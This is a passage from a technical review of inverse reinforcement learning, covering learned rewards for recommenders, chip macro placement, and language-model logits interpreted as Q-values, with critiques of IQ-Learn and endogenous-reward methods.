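|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four-room navigation | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The pooled method was also 4 to 13 times faster. Tran and colleagues then made the recommender system offer less of each user's favourite genre. Behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn were competitive when the system was unchanged. For every extra 10 per cent of time that a policy spent in states missing from the user's own log, the normalised return fell by about 17 points with IQ-Learn and 18 with GenPQR, but showed no clear decline with the pooled method. The simulated rewards came from only four hidden preferences,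 which favours a method that assumes a few shared functions. Tran and colleagues have not yet tested the pooled method on real behaviour.

### Expert rewards for chip design

Chip designers must decide where to put large blocks of circuitry, called macros. Reinforcement learning methods for this task usually reward short wiring, but engineers also have aims that are hard to formalise, such as avoiding awkward gaps. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead learned rewards from finished layouts. For each of two chips, they collected 50 layouts made with an expert's help. They turned each layout into a trajectory by assuming an order in which the expert placed the macros.

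They compared two learned rewards. EIM-D is the reward implied by IQ-Learn's Q-function, and EIM-P is learned by treating the expert's position for each macro as preferable to a random one. The table shows how often each reward was higher for the expert's position than for every alternative in a random sample.

| Chip | Wire-length reward | EIM-D | EIM-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133, used in training | 54% | 77% | 99% |
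| ariane136, new but similar | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue1, used in training | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| superblue18, new and different | 14% | 38% | 9% |

On superblue18, EIM-P did no better than chance. EIM-D transferred better but was still wrong most of the time. This measure doesn't test the true reward, because an expert may accept a low immediate reward for a later benefit.

Chen and colleagues then trained placement policies on each reward. On superblue1, the policy trained with EIM-D needed 121.5 metres of wiring, compared with 139.4 for the same network trained on wire length and 108.5 for the expert. On seven new chips, EIM-D had the best average rank of five methods for wire length and congestion, but ranked third for the worst timing violation.

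These are good results for a reward learned from a single chip, but they don't show that IQ-Learn recovered the experts' values. Placement is deterministic, so when we sum the discounted IQ-Learn rewards for a layout, the state values cancel except at the start and end. The rest of the sum is the discounted log-probability of the expert-like choices under the softmax of Q. Chen and colleagues didn't compare EIM-D with a policy cloned from the same layouts, so it's unclear how much the reward added.

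### Next-token logits as Q-values

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the text with that token added. For each possible token, the model calculates a number f(s,a), called a logit, and the softmax of the logits gives the token probabilities. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both raise the probability of the tokens in existing text, so they are forms of behavioural cloning.

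*Generalist Reward Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats the logits as Q-values. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it proves that they represent the optimal Q-function for a particular offline inverse reinforcement learning objective, assuming near-optimal training text. The inverse soft Bellman operator then gives a reward for every token:

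r(s,a) = f(s,a) - gamma LSE f(s',.).

The link follows because IQ-Learn without its regulariser is equivalent to behavioural cloning. With f in place of Q, the unregularised objective is the log-probability of the next token, which ordinary training maximises. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

However, the training text can't determine the level of the logits in each state, just as an expert's choices can't determine the level of Q*. The level of the logits depends on the network's design, starting weights and any regularisation.

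Deterministic transitions help in some ways. The learner knows the next state exactly, so it can calculate the reward without a transition model. The state values also cancel in every individual response, not just on average. If gamma is 1 and the value after the end of the text is zero, the rewards in a response add up to

LSE f(s_0,.) + the log-probability of the response,

where s_0 is the prompt. The first term is the same for all responses to that prompt, so the arbitrary levels don't affect their ranking. They do affect comparisons between prompts and the scores of unfinished responses.

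The ambiguity is as large as possible for individual tokens. A piece of text can arise in only one way, by adding its last token to the text before it, so we can give the last token of any unfinished text any reward by choosing that text's value. Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, whose logarithms are -0.7 and -2.3. Rewards of 10 and -13 have the same total as the logarithms, -3, and belong to a reward function that implies the same model. Without a further assumption, we can't tell from token rewards which step in a chain of reasoning was wrong.

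The sum above gives an error bound for complete responses. If the estimated log-probability of every token is within e of the expert's, the estimated total for a response of H tokens is wrong by at most He, apart from the constant for the prompt. The policy with the highest estimated total is then at most 2He worse than the best policy. With 500 tokens and an e of 0.01, that is a loss of at most 10 units. The bound requires accurate probabilities even for tokens that good writers almost never use, which are the hardest to estimate.

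### Testing rewards from language models

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary training with IQ-Learn, which adds a penalty on the square of each token's implied reward. The models had 250 million to 3 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQ-Learn improved performance slightly and increased the diversity of responses by more. It also overfitted less on a small dataset. Letting the model learn from its own responses increased diversity further but hardly improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model that can only add tokens can't undo a mistake, whereas a robot can often return to its route.

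They also measured the rank correlation between a response's total implied reward and its quality. ROUGE-1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Quality measure | IQ-Learn | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | -0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | -0.05 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer, with calculator | 0.17 | -0.02 |

The rewards from ordinary logits were almost unrelated to quality, which is evidence against using them directly to compare responses across prompts. IQ-Learn's rewards were more informative, but for this test IQ-Learn also trained on some of the model's own responses and learned to distinguish them from the demonstrations. The correlations may therefore partly reflect similarity to the demonstrations, which also raises ROUGE and BLEU scores.

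### Training a language model on its own rewards

Li, Vu and colleagues train the fine-tuned model further using each token's reward relative to a baseline. The resulting models outperformed the original ones on instruction-following benchmarks. As with a robot's cloned policy, exact training at the original temperature can't explain the improvement, because the model is already optimal when its own log-probabilities are the reward.

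Without the entropy bonus, training favours the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this "triviality bias". For a single token, the best policy always picks the most probable one, which can make open-ended writing bland. The paper's correction compares a model fine-tuned on good writing in one field with a general model, and adjusts the result according to the token's probability. Wording that is common everywhere therefore gets a lower reward than wording typical of good writing in that field.

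Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, argue that rewards based on logits measure how likely a reasoning step is, not whether it is logically sound. Their method samples several solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check on the final result, and trains the model towards a consensus of them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5 to 14.2 per cent higher than with standard logit-based rewards.

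LC-ERD's reward formula starts from the logits, but its state values cancel, leaving log pi and a shaping term. Chen, Jiang and colleagues prove that this shaping preserves the optimal policies. The check on final results adds information that the logits lack, so it is a more likely source of the improvement than any values recovered from the logits.
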